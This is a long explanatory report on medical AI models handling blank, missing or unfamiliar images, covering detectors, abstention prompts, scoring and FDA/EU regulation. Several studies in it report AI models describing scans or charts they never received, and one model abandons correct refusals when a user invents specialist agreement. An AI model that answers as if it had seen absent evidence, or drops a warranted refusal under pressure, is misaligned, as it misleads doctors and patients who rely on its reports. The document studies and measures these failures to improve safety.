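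That result would reverse if unfamiliar cases were more common or if false alarms carried a smaller penalty. Unfamiliar conditions are common in the skin clinic. Guha Roy and Ren mention an earlier study in which rare conditions made up about 20% of cases. With 20,000 unfamiliar cases in 100,000, the same detector would cut the total penalty from 20,000 points to 3,000. The 0.5-point penalty is also high for a false alarm that a technician can clear at a glance. At 0.01 points each, the 4,975 false alarms would add up to about 50 points, and the original detector would clearly be worth having.

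### Unfamiliar images that the model reads correctly

A hospital needs to know whether a model's finding is wrong, but an out-of-distribution detector measures only whether the image is unusual. A model may read a film from a new scanner perfectly well, and most of the chest models in *CheXternal* read photographs of X-rays nearly that well. A model may also misread an ordinary film with a faint tumour, and the detector would not flag it because the image is not unusual.

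Across 16 combinations of outcome and scan setting, Zhao and colleagues measured how closely a detector's ability to recognise unfamiliar scans was related to the survival model's drop in performance on them. They scored the model with the *concordance index*, roughly the chance that it ranks two patients' risks in the right order. The index for the spread of cancer to distant parts of the body fell from 0.891 to 0.593 with a new exposure time, while the index for overall survival fell by only 0.001 with a new slice thickness.

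The best detector in the study was hardly any better at recognising the harmful changes than the harmless ones. The correlation between detection and harm was 0.26, or 0.05 using only the rank order. Anthony and colleagues found a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.39 between how well a Mahalanobis detector recognised each ink colour and how much accuracy fell.

Chance may explain some of the weakness in Zhao's result. Each test group had only 100 patients, and some outcomes were rare. Cancer returned in nearby lymph nodes or tissue in 134 of the 2,366 patients, so a group of 100 would contain about six such cases. An index calculated from six cases can vary widely by chance, which lowers any correlation.

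Rejecting unfamiliar images causes the most trouble after a change of scanner, when a detector may hold back thousands of images that the model reads well. Rejecting a knee film sent to a chest model loses nothing, because every finding the model can return for it is wrong. To check whether a detector is holding back usable images, a hospital can have radiologists read a few hundred flagged but valid studies, then compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on studies that passed. If the two are about the same, the threshold is too strict or the detector is responding to a difference that doesn't affect accuracy.

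## Getting a vision-language model to decline

A vision-language model can decline in words, which most classifiers cannot do. Developers can encourage this by adding an instruction to the prompt, training the model further, running a separate detector, or comparing the model's answers with and without the image. A model can still fail to decline after detecting the problem, for example by reporting that an image is blank and then giving a diagnosis.

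### Noticing a blank image and answering anyway

Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, gave a leading vision-language model 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians. Each had five options and an image, such as an ECG, a CT scan or a tissue slide. The model answered every question once with the real image and once with a white placeholder of the same size. The instructions allowed it to abstain if the image was absent or unreadable.

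With the placeholder, 35 of the model's responses described the image as missing or unusable, but 29 of them still answered the question. The model abstained on 6 questions in one run and 4 in a repeat run. It never abstained with the real images.

A model can notice a problem with an image and still answer the question. Because it writes one token at a time, a sentence such as "the image appears blank" may make a refusal more likely, but an option letter can still follow. The exam format also encourages an answer, because each question lists five options and the written case often gives enough clues to choose one. On 38 questions that the model had always answered correctly in earlier tests, with or without the image, it got 37 right with the placeholder. A doctor who reads "I cannot see the image, but the answer is C" gets the warning, but software that extracts only the letter C discards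 it.

The researchers then challenged every answer ten times in a row. In one version, they only asked whether the model was sure and told it to reconsider. In the other, they claimed that three specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a particular wrong option. The model abandoned every abstention. In one case, it first refused correctly, then described the blank image in two incompatible ways, then retracted the descriptions and carried on as before.

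The model was no less likely to change an answer based on a real image. The first mild challenge changed 62.5% of answers given with the image and 51.8% of those given without it. Citing the invented specialists changed 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively. Challenging an answer therefore doesn't show a user whether it rests on the image. These percentages come from fewer than 60 questions each. A second leading model changed only about a third of its answers when told of the specialists, again with little difference between real and blank images. The first model's loss of every abstention may therefore reflect a weakness of that model more than of such models in general.

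Felizzi and colleagues also warn that challenging a model does harm, since 99 of 100 changed answers on the 38 questions went from right to wrong. That figure means little because they had chosen questions the model got right, so almost any change had to be for the worse.

### Making the model classify the image first

The Italian prompt merely allowed the model to abstain. A stronger instruction requires it to judge the image before answering. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested such an instruction on 14 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The model must first give the image one of three labels, which are "related" to the question, "unrelated", and "blank or noise". It then answers if the label is "related" and writes a fixed refusal otherwise. Because the label is on its own line, software can check it and withhold any answer the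 model gives when it should have refused.

The test used 19,004 image-question pairs from ten collections, five of them biomedical. Each question appeared in four pairs: with its own image, another from the same collection, one from a different collection, and a black one. Three quarters of the pairs were therefore invalid. The paper's "mirage rate" is the number of invalid pairs answered as a share of *all* pairs, so a model that never declines scores 75%. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of invalid pairs answered, which is easier to interpret.

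With a plain prompt, the models answered between 76% and 100% of the invalid pairs. The prompt probably inflated those rates, because it required a direct answer without explanation, and only a letter for multiple-choice questions, which left little room to mention a missing image.

With the classifying prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 15% of the invalid pairs and GPT-5.4 answered 24%. Weaker models improved much less. Gemma3-4B still answered 81%, and BLIP2 answered all of them. Phi-3.5-Vision answered only 12%, but only because it labelled nearly every image as unrelated, including the right ones. The prompt's wording also matters. Asking for a label leaves open whether a usable image has arrived, unlike the instruction to rely on visual evidence, which raised the mirage rate in Asadi's test.

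### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model on blank and unrelated images with a refusal as the correct answer, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes. The training set needs plenty of valid images, or the model may learn to refuse every image. The invalid images need to be varied, since the skin-lesion contest winner's own "none of the above" pictures hardly helped with the outliers in the test.

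Other medical researchers train models to state how likely they are to be right, so that a person can review the doubtful cases. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) does this for written reports, with confidence on a scale up to 10. Before training, the reports the model gave a 10 were barely better than all those it gave 6 or above, with average quality scores of 0.447 and 0.426. After training, the averages were 0.642 and 0.471. The trained model gave 53 reports a 10, compared with 1,379 before training.

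What training rewards can greatly affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), a small model answered questions about pathology images with an expected calibration error of 0.517. Training that rewarded only correct answers improved accuracy slightly but raised the calibration error to 0.634. A method that also scored the model's stated confidence lowered the error to 0.218.

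These two studies concern how well a model estimates the reliability of its answers about real scans, where low confidence means the scan is hard to read. A model may learn to do this well and still give high-confidence answers when the scan is missing.

### A separate detector, step by step

Miah and colleagues built a detector that controls whether the user sees the model's answer. It resembles an out-of-distribution detector, but it compares the image with the question instead of with a set of training images. An ordinary chest film therefore fails if the question is about a wrist.

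The software has a gate that stops blank images. It treats an image as blank if the standard deviation of its grey values is 10.78 or less. Real images in the test typically had a value around 50. The software also measures whether some patches vary more than others, because in pure noise they all vary by about the same amount. If no image arrives, the software substitutes an all-black one, which the gate then stops.

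The gate caught all 4,751 blank inputs. The paper describes every one as a black image, so this was an easy test and doesn't show how well the gate handles noise. The gate also stopped 120 real images with little contrast, 52 of them from the microscope collection.

CLIP, a general model that compares pictures with sentences, estimates whether the picture is medical or an everyday scene. This estimate is only one of the inputs to the last step.

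**The match between question and image.** CLIP's image encoder processes the picture's patches through 32 layers. At each layer, the software measures the similarity between every patch and the question, and averages the ten best-matching patches. In an analysis of five collections, this average started at about 0.12 for all real images. It rose to about 0.20 in the later layers if the image matched the question and stayed below 0.14 if it did not. The software combines four numbers into one score:

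$$\text{IAS} = 0.50\,f + 0.25\,l + 0.15\,g + 0.10\,s$$

Here $f$ is the similarity between the whole image and the question at the last layer, $l$ is the average similarity over the later half of the layers, $g$ is $l$ minus the average over the earlier half, and $s$ is the slope of the similarity across the layers. Suppose a matching image has $f = 0.27$, $l = 0.20$, $g = 0.08$ and $s = 0.005$. Its score is 0.135 + 0.05 + 0.012 + 0.0005, or about 0.20. An unrelated image with $f = 0.15$, $l = 0.13$, $g = 0.015$ and $s = 0.001$ scores about 0.11. A threshold between these scores separates the two images without any training.

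Tracking the match through the layers adds little. The final similarity $f$ alone had an AUC of 0.824 for separating matching from unrelated images, compared with 0.814 for the combined score. The final similarity from another encoder, SigLIP, also did better than the combined score when both ran behind the same blank gate (0.908 against 0.880). A developer could probably skip the layer tracking and use a good encoder's final similarity.

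**The model's own judgement.** The vision-language model labels the image using the classifying prompt and drafts an answer.

A set of decision trees, trained on 4,000 labelled pairs, combines eleven numbers from the earlier steps to classify each pair as related or not. If it is related, the user sees the draft. Otherwise, the user sees "I cannot answer based on the given image." The checks added 174 milliseconds (6.5%) to the vision-language model's 2,675 milliseconds.

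The researchers also asked the same question many times and measured how much the answers varied. This method was only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.606), because a model can produce the same false finding every time.

### What the detector lets through

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the answering model, the detector accepted none of the 3,751 black images. It accepted 147 of 3,751 images from a different collection (3.9%) and 752 of 3,751 from the same collection (20.0%). It did worst on ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, where it accepted 266 of the 400 swapped films.

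Some of those acceptances are hardly errors. A model can answer "Is there a pleural effusion?" from any chest film. The detector cannot determine from the image or the question that the film belongs to another patient, so catching that mistake requires the patient's records.

Unfamiliar material is a more serious problem for a hospital that buys such a detector. When the researchers trained the detector without ReXVQA and then tested it on that dataset with GPT-5.4, the mirage rate was 24.4%. The gate stops all black images, so nearly half of the real but unrelated images must have passed.

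### The cost of refusing valid images

With the detector, every model in the table answered fewer invalid pairs, but the detector also refused between a fifth and a third of the valid ones. The paper doesn't list refusals of valid pairs for the prompt alone, but its accuracy figures set an upper limit, because these refusals can't outnumber the total errors.

| Model | Invalid pairs answered, prompt alone | Valid pairs refused, prompt alone | Invalid pairs answered, detector | Valid pairs refused, detector |
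|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.3% | At most about 3% | 8.3% | 20.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.1% | At most about 2% | 9.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.2% | At most about 6% | 8.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.6% | At most about 2% | 9.1% | 26.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80.9% | At most about 18% | 8.2% | 35.4% |

The detector's value depends on how often users send invalid images. Suppose a hospital's assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.8, receives 10,000 questions, 100 of them with an invalid image. With the prompt alone, it answers about 15 of those 100 and refuses up to about 280 valid questions. With the detector, it answers about 8 and refuses about 2,040 valid questions. The detector prevents 7 unfounded answers but adds roughly 1,760 refusals, or about 250 for each answer prevented. Few doctors would keep using a tool that refused so many valid questions. The case for the detector is much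 stronger with Gemma3-4B, where it prevents 73 unfounded answers instead of 7.

Three-quarters of the pairs in the detector's training data were invalid, which encourages it to refuse. A developer could retrain it on a more realistic mix, raise the threshold for refusing, or use the blank gate alone. The gate refused less than 1% of the valid images in the test, and it covers failed uploads.

A user who insists that the scan is attached may talk a model out of its refusal, as happened with the Italian questions. A separate detector runs outside the conversation, so insisting can't change the outcome as long as the software doesn't let the model overrule the detector. The percentages don't measure this advantage.

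### Comparing answers with and without the image

Software can also run the comparison from *Mirage Probes* while a model is in use, and treat matching answers as a sign that the model may have ignored the image:

1. It sends the question with the image and keeps the answer.
2. It sends the same question without the image.
3. It compares the two answers, and withholds or flags the first one if they agree.

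This needs at least one extra run of the model for each question, which roughly doubles the computation, while the detector adds 6.5%. Written answers also need a step to decide whether two differently worded descriptions agree.

The comparison works well for missing images. If no image arrived, both runs have the same input, so a deterministic model will give the same answer both times. Asadi's group reports a mirage rate of zero in a companion study of heart imaging that used a comparison protocol. But a system that declines every question also has a mirage rate of zero, so the figure has to be read alongside the share of valid scans refused.

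That share could be large. In the Italian study, the model consistently gave the same correct answer with and without the image on 38 of the 60 questions. A strict comparison would withhold all 38 answers, even though they were correct and the model had the real image. Exam questions with long case histories are an extreme example, but questions without a case history have a similar problem. If a model answers No to "Is there a fracture?" by default, every correct No about a healthy wrist matches the default and looks suspicious.

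Comparing a model's answers with and without the image can also miss blank and unrelated images. In Lotfinia's tests, Qwen3-VL never said Yes about the noise image but sometimes said Yes when given no image. The two answers differ on those questions, so a developer comparing them would conclude that the model had used the image. The developer could add a third run with another patient's scan, but this would take still more computation. Comparing answers is probably better suited to auditing a model on a few hundred cases than to screening every question in a clinic.

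### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give no credit for declining, so a model loses nothing by guessing. RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, changes the scoring. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases.

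The model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Each of the 200 cases is worth up to 10 points, so the maximum is 2,000. A model that gives every diagnosis at full confidence and gets 80 right and 120 wrong scores 800 − 1,200, or −400. If it had answered "I don't know" on 100 of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 600 with the same 80 correct diagnoses.

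The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led a third ranking, based on how well a model recognises the cases it should hand to a person. Open-weight and specialised medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, so medical training didn't teach the specialised models when to decline.

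Accuracy had improved quickly before this. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) introduced the first version of the benchmark, which had 50 cases, and the best model was right on about 30% of them. By November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported 51% accuracy for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

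How often a model should decline depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining scores 0, then a model with a probability $p$ of being right gains by answering when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

RadLE 2.0 sets $c$ to 1 for answers given at full confidence, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong finding were nine times as bad as a right one is good ($c = 9$), the model should decline unless it is at least 90% sure.

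*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on Spain's exam for medical residents and found that no rule for abstaining at low confidence raised their scores. One reason is probably that the exam takes off only a third of a point for a wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The models were also overconfident, with average confidence of 0.91 to 0.99 but accuracy of 0.62 to 0.76.

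All the images in RadLE 2.0 are valid but hard to read, so a high score doesn't show that a model will decline a blank one. The formula also fails for missing images, because $p$ can be high without any image. The Italian model answered 37 of 38 questions correctly when a white rectangle replaced the scan, so any rule based on its chance of being right would have led it to answer.

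## What regulators require of input checks

American and European rules require manufacturers to describe the images that their diagnostic software accepts. The main American rules for such software do not expressly require it to detect images outside that description. A product whose manual limits it to adult frontal chest X-rays can therefore still return a finding for an image of a knee, which leaves the hospital to check the images.

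Much of the detail on input checks is advice that manufacturers may decline to follow. In the United States, FDA guidance is not binding, unlike regulations, and the word "should" in it marks a recommendation.

### The American rules for imaging software

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are class II (moderate risk) and reached the market through *510(k) clearance*, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Class II devices must also meet *special controls*, binding requirements for one type of device. The table lists the special controls that concern input images, taken from the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

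| Rule | Type of software | What the manufacturer must provide | Express duty to detect an invalid image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Triage, which moves urgent scans up the worklist | Compatible scanners and protocols, "requirements for input images", situations in which the software may fail | None |
| 21 CFR 892.2070 | Detection, which marks possible abnormalities | Description of inputs, compatible scanners and protocols, situations in which the software may fail | None |
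| 21 CFR 892.2090 | Detection and diagnosis | The same as for detection | None |
| 21 CFR 886.1100 | Retinal screening | Type of image, minimum camera specifications, warnings about what affects image quality, training in taking good pictures | None, but the manufacturer must plan for operator failures |

The radiology rules give poor image quality as an example of when software may fail, but they do not mention blank files or the wrong body part. The same is true of 21 CFR 892.2055, a rule issued in June 2026 for software that takes measurements from scans.

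The triage rule provides a different kind of safeguard by barring the software from removing cases from the reading queue, so a radiologist should still read every scan. This limits the harm when the software scores a blank film as normal. It offers less protection to patients whose scans are read later because the software moved a misrouted knee film ahead of them.

The retinal rule comes closest to requiring an input check. Under the eCFR text, the manufacturer must document measures to manage the failure of any part of the software "with respect to incorrect patient reports and operator failures". A nurse photographing an eyelid instead of the retina is an operator failure, and an image-quality check is an obvious way to manage it. The manufacturer must also test how much results vary with the user and the camera, and whether its training improves users' performance. These requirements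 are stricter than the radiology ones, probably because retinal software may give a result without a doctor reading the image.

All four rules also require a *hazard analysis*, in which the manufacturer lists what could go wrong and how it will control each risk. A manufacturer that lists "wrong body part" as a hazard must address it, but it can choose how, and it may argue that a warning in the manual is enough.

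### What clearance records disclose

Public clearance records give buyers some idea of which images a product accepts. The entry for Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, in a copy published by Innolitics, describes software that analyses adult chest X-rays for fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung. A child's X-ray is therefore outside the product's stated use, but this description does not require the software to check the patient's age.

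VisionQuest's Image Quality Analyzer, also listed on Innolitics, is a stand-alone program that analyses the quality of retinal photographs. It accepts JPEG files from four named camera models, and the FDA cleared it in December 2020. Its official indications for use cover only "importing, displaying, and managing images", not judging or rejecting them, which is surprising for a program whose main purpose is to check image quality.

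A hospital would learn more from knowing what share of images a product rejected in testing, why it rejected them, and what happened to those patients. The FDA's latest advice on public summaries, in the draft guidance described below, covers the type of model, its limitations, the test data and the statistical uncertainty of its results, but not the rejection rate.

### The FDA's draft guidance

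The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains the agency's most detailed advice on input data. It recommends what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell an AI-enabled device. Several passages are relevant to invalid images, but none mentions a blank scan or a wrong body part as a test case.

| Topic | What the manufacturer should do | Would it expose a finding on a knee film? |
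|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Describe the inputs, and tell users how to ensure that data are compatible and appropriate | No, it informs the user |
| Quality control | Describe any quality checks on input data, including those from other companies | Only if the product has such a check |
| Robustness | Test "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as the risk warrants | Yes, if the manufacturer treats misrouted films as foreseeable |
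| Cybersecurity | Test the software with malformed inputs | Probably not |
| Monitoring after sale | Look for missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types | Probably not |

The draft's cybersecurity passage includes the closest thing to a standard invalid-input test, *fuzz testing*, in which a tester sends a program broken or random data to see whether it crashes or lets an attacker in. This could reveal how the software handles a truncated file, but a wrong-type image such as a knee film would pass because its file is well formed. The same passage suggests strict checks that input data conform to expected patterns, but as a defence against images that someone has altered to fool the model.

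The robustness passage matters most, and its effect depends on which inputs count as foreseeable. The published error rates for body-part tags make it hard to argue that a mislabelled film is unforeseeable. That argument is easier to make for a photograph of a flower in a hospital's X-ray queue.

The draft also lets developers remove incorrect or incomplete records before training, but says they should process test data only in ways that match what the model will encounter in use. They should justify any exclusions from the test data as matching the processing in the finished product. If a developer removes every blurred film by hand before testing, the reported accuracy applies only when someone also removes blurred films in use.

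In an appendix, the FDA warns about quality gates that make a product look better than it is. Its hypothetical example compares two phone-based programs, A and B, that detect a skin disease with the same diagnostic model. Program A has the stricter gate, and it may appear more accurate because it rejects some good pictures of difficult cases.

Suppose 200 patients have the disease, and the model detects it in 152 of 160 clear-cut cases and 20 of 40 difficult ones. If B accepts every image, its sensitivity is 172 / 200, or 86%. If A rejects the 40 difficult cases, its sensitivity is 152 / 160, or 95%. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report the share of rejected images and calculate a worst case that counts every rejected image as an error. For A, that gives 152 / 200, or 76%. A similar calculation put IDx-DR's sensitivity below its trial's goal.

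The draft also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control", so a warning in the manual may not be enough. An FDA reviewer could cite that sentence when asking a manufacturer for an input check, although the manufacturer could reply that the document is only a draft.

The document has been a draft since 7 January 2025, and even the final version will only be advice. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

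### The FDA's own research on unfamiliar inputs

FDA laboratories also develop test methods. The agency's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists a project called "Detection of Out-of-distribution Inputs", alongside one on gradual changes in data and one on comparing a model's performance across hospitals. The FDA is doing this work because data unlike any used to develop a model "can lead to unexpected outputs". It expects the tools to help both hospitals and manufacturers.

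The programme's public description gives no method or results for the project. Because the programme is about monitoring, the project seems meant to produce a tool for products already in use rather than an entry test for new ones. If the laboratory published a standard set of unsuitable images with a scoring method, reviewers could ask for results on it, and manufacturers would not each have to invent their own test.

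### Europe and the international principles

The European Union regulates diagnostic software under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and from the way the software interacts with other computer systems. The product must also have suitable means to limit the danger if a single fault occurs. These duties are broad enough to cover a mislabelled film, but the manufacturer and its assessor decide on the remedy, as with the American hazard analysis.

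The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds more specific duties for high-risk systems. Medical software counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, which is the case for most diagnostic software. Three articles concern input data:

- **Article 13** requires instructions that include, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. They must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health.
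- **Article 15** requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means.
- **Article 26** requires the organisation that uses the system to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose, to the extent that it controls those data.

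Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the best legal basis for an input check. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to inconsistencies in their environment, and a chest label on a knee film is clearly one. But that wording sets no measurable standard. Article 26 makes hospitals partly responsible for the input data they control. Hospitals that write their own routing rules have that control, but those whose vendor selects the images may not.

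The Act's 2024 text applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Either way, a hospital buying a chest model in late 2026 cannot yet rely on these duties.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They include testing under clinically relevant conditions, giving users clear information, and monitoring models in use. The principles are voluntary and too general to settle whether a product must reject a blank image.

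### Where chatbots that read scans stand

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends largely on what the seller intends it for. A program sold for diagnosing fractures from X-rays is a device, but a general assistant that a user asks about an X-ray may not be, even if both use the same model.

American law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations, if doctors can review the basis for those recommendations and other conditions are met. The exemption does not cover software intended to analyse medical images, so a chatbot's developer would have to argue that it never intended the product to read scans. That argument is weaker if the company's advertising shows someone uploading a scan.

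No generative AI device appears to have had FDA authorisation by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the FDA published a discussion paper in August, the trade news site MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used the technology "in a regulated way". Several announcements from 2026 could give the opposite impression:

| Product | What it does | FDA decision |
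|---|---|---|
| RecovryAI's application | Generates answers for patients | Breakthrough designation, March |
| Aidoc's First Read | Drafts reports on chest X-rays | Breakthrough designation, announced in June |
| DeepHealth's Chest XRay | Marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays | Clearance, announced in September |
| Harrison.ai's reporting software | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, announced in November |

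A *breakthrough designation* gives a company closer contact with the FDA while it develops a product and seeks authorisation, but does not permit the company to sell the product. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) and Harrison.ai's own announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), both report the granting of this designation.

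DeepHealth's chest X-ray product has FDA clearance, and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as built on a *foundation model*, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt. But the product's stated purpose is to find and mark abnormalities, not to write reports, so its clearance is not a precedent for a chatbot.

The August paper may lead to rules for such products, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper contains 26 questions, on risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring, AI agents, and foundation-model files that several device makers could refer to. Such a file could help with missing images, since a company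 that builds a reporting tool on someone else's model may not know how that model responds when an upload fails.

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluating devices before sale. Declining to describe a missing scan would be an easy competency to define and test. Under the proposed framework, the FDA would also grade risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. On that scale, a program that gives diagnoses directly to patients should face a harder test than one that drafts reports for a radiologist to check.

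For now, general assistants are the products most likely to receive a photograph of a flower or no image at all, and the least likely to have gone through medical review. British regulators face the same problem. In October 2026 they discussed new frameworks for generative products with their American counterparts, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

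### Why adverse-event reports reveal little

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes many of the reports. If findings on wrong inputs regularly caused serious harm that people recognised, some of these reports should describe it. An absence of such reports would be weak evidence of safety, because most findings on wrong inputs would never lead to a report.

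A radiologist who sees a pneumonia flag on a knee film will probably dismiss it. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions. The manufacturer may not consider the false flag a malfunction. If the manual limits the product to chest films, the software has met its specification, and the error belongs to whoever submitted the knee film. This reporting duty does not apply to chatbots that are not legally devices.

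Suppose hospitals' models return 1,000 findings on invalid images in a year. Staff catch 990 of them, and each of the other 10 harms a patient. If each harmful case has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a report that mentions the invalid image, the FDA would receive one report on average, with a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of receiving none. The reports also don't show how many invalid images the software received, so a count of them can't be converted into a rate without that number.

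Logs from input checks would be much better evidence. Software at the London hospital trust stopped 27 scans because they showed the wrong body part, and the trust learned more about misrouting from that number than it could have from any national injury database.

### Should an invalid-input test be mandatory?

A regulator could require every manufacturer of imaging software to run its product on a set of unsuitable images before sale. The set might include a blank frame, the wrong body part, the wrong view, another modality and an incomplete series. The manufacturer would report how many of the images received a finding without a warning.

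The best argument for such a test is that it takes little work and would expose a failure that accuracy figures don't show. Yi and colleagues gave a prize-winning bone-age program just 350 unsuitable pictures, and it accepted all of them. A manufacturer could run a test of that size in an afternoon. Hospitals can test products themselves, but it makes little sense for hundreds of them to repeat the same work, and small clinics may never do it.

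Industry generally argues that heavier regulation delays useful products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It adds that the calibration can be wrong "in either direction", so it does not oppose all testing. A few hundred extra images would add very little to the cost of a clinical study, but a requirement to redesign the product after a poor result could add much more.

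Setting a pass mark is harder. A product that rejected nearly every image, including valid ones, as Phi-3.5-Vision did, could pass. The test would therefore also have to count how many valid images are rejected, and the acceptable number depends on the product. In an emergency department, for example, a false rejection may delay the diagnosis of a stroke.

Developers would also train their products on a published test set. A product that passes a fixed test of blank frames and knee images may do no better on invalid images that the test leaves out. Similarly, the models that passed Gurram's blank-image test still reported lesions that had been erased. Regulators could keep the test images secret and replace them regularly, at some expense.

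The size of the test matters as well. If a product rejects all $n$ images of a certain kind, the highest failure rate $p$ still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With 50 knee films, $p$ is 5.8%, so a product that rejects all 50 could still accept one knee film in 20 in the long run. With 300 films, $p$ is 1%. Blank frames need far fewer repeats, because a network gives the same blank frame the same score every time.

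Some manufacturers may object that the hospital's archive or AI platform already screens the images. To allow for this, the test could cover the product together with any checks its instructions require. A manufacturer that relies on the hospital to filter out children's X-rays would then have to say so plainly in its instructions.

These points support requiring tests and publication of their results, rather than setting a single pass mark for every product. The published results should show the share of each kind of invalid image that received a finding, alongside the share of valid images refused. A firm minimum is easiest to justify for blank and missing images, because any finding on them is wrong and a simple check stops them while refusing almost no valid scans.

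The FDA could write such a test into the special controls for each type of software, or recommend it when it finalises the 2025 draft. A recommendation would be quicker but not binding. Oversight may also loosen. The Congressional Research Service notes that several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration for exemption from 510(k) notification. Exempt products would still have to meet their special controls, but the FDA would not review the manufacturer's evidence before sale, and manufacturers could easily skip a test that was only recommended.

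## What carries over to general-purpose assistants

A general-purpose assistant accepts files such as photographs, contracts and spreadsheets, and answers questions on almost any subject. Many also work as *agents*, calling tools such as a web search or a program that opens files and using the results in later steps. An assistant can therefore invent the contents of a missing chart or an empty spreadsheet, much as a medical model can invent a finding for a missing scan.

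### Questions about charts that never arrived

OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and gave the questions to two of its models. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the older model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI classified the text of the responses, so "confident" refers to their wording.

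OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on similar cases. OpenAI gave it tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some requests lacked an image or other important content, while other tasks involved a browsing tool that did not work or returned error codes.

The test closely resembled this training, so 9% may be too optimistic for less familiar requests. A group of models that included GPT-5 averaged more than 60% on Asadi and colleagues' image-free questions. GPT-5 also improved much less on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. It declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

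In December 2025, OpenAI published results for GPT-5.2, this time separating chart questions with strict answer-format rules from those with lenient ones. The table shows the share of responses OpenAI counted as deceptive, its term for responses that misrepresent the model's actions or internal reasoning.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, all prompts | 87% | 9% | – | – |
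| Missing charts, strict output rules | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient output rules | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model report that a chart is missing. But GPT-5.2 also did much worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules, so strict formats cannot fully explain the rise. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 was evidently easy to lose in a later model.

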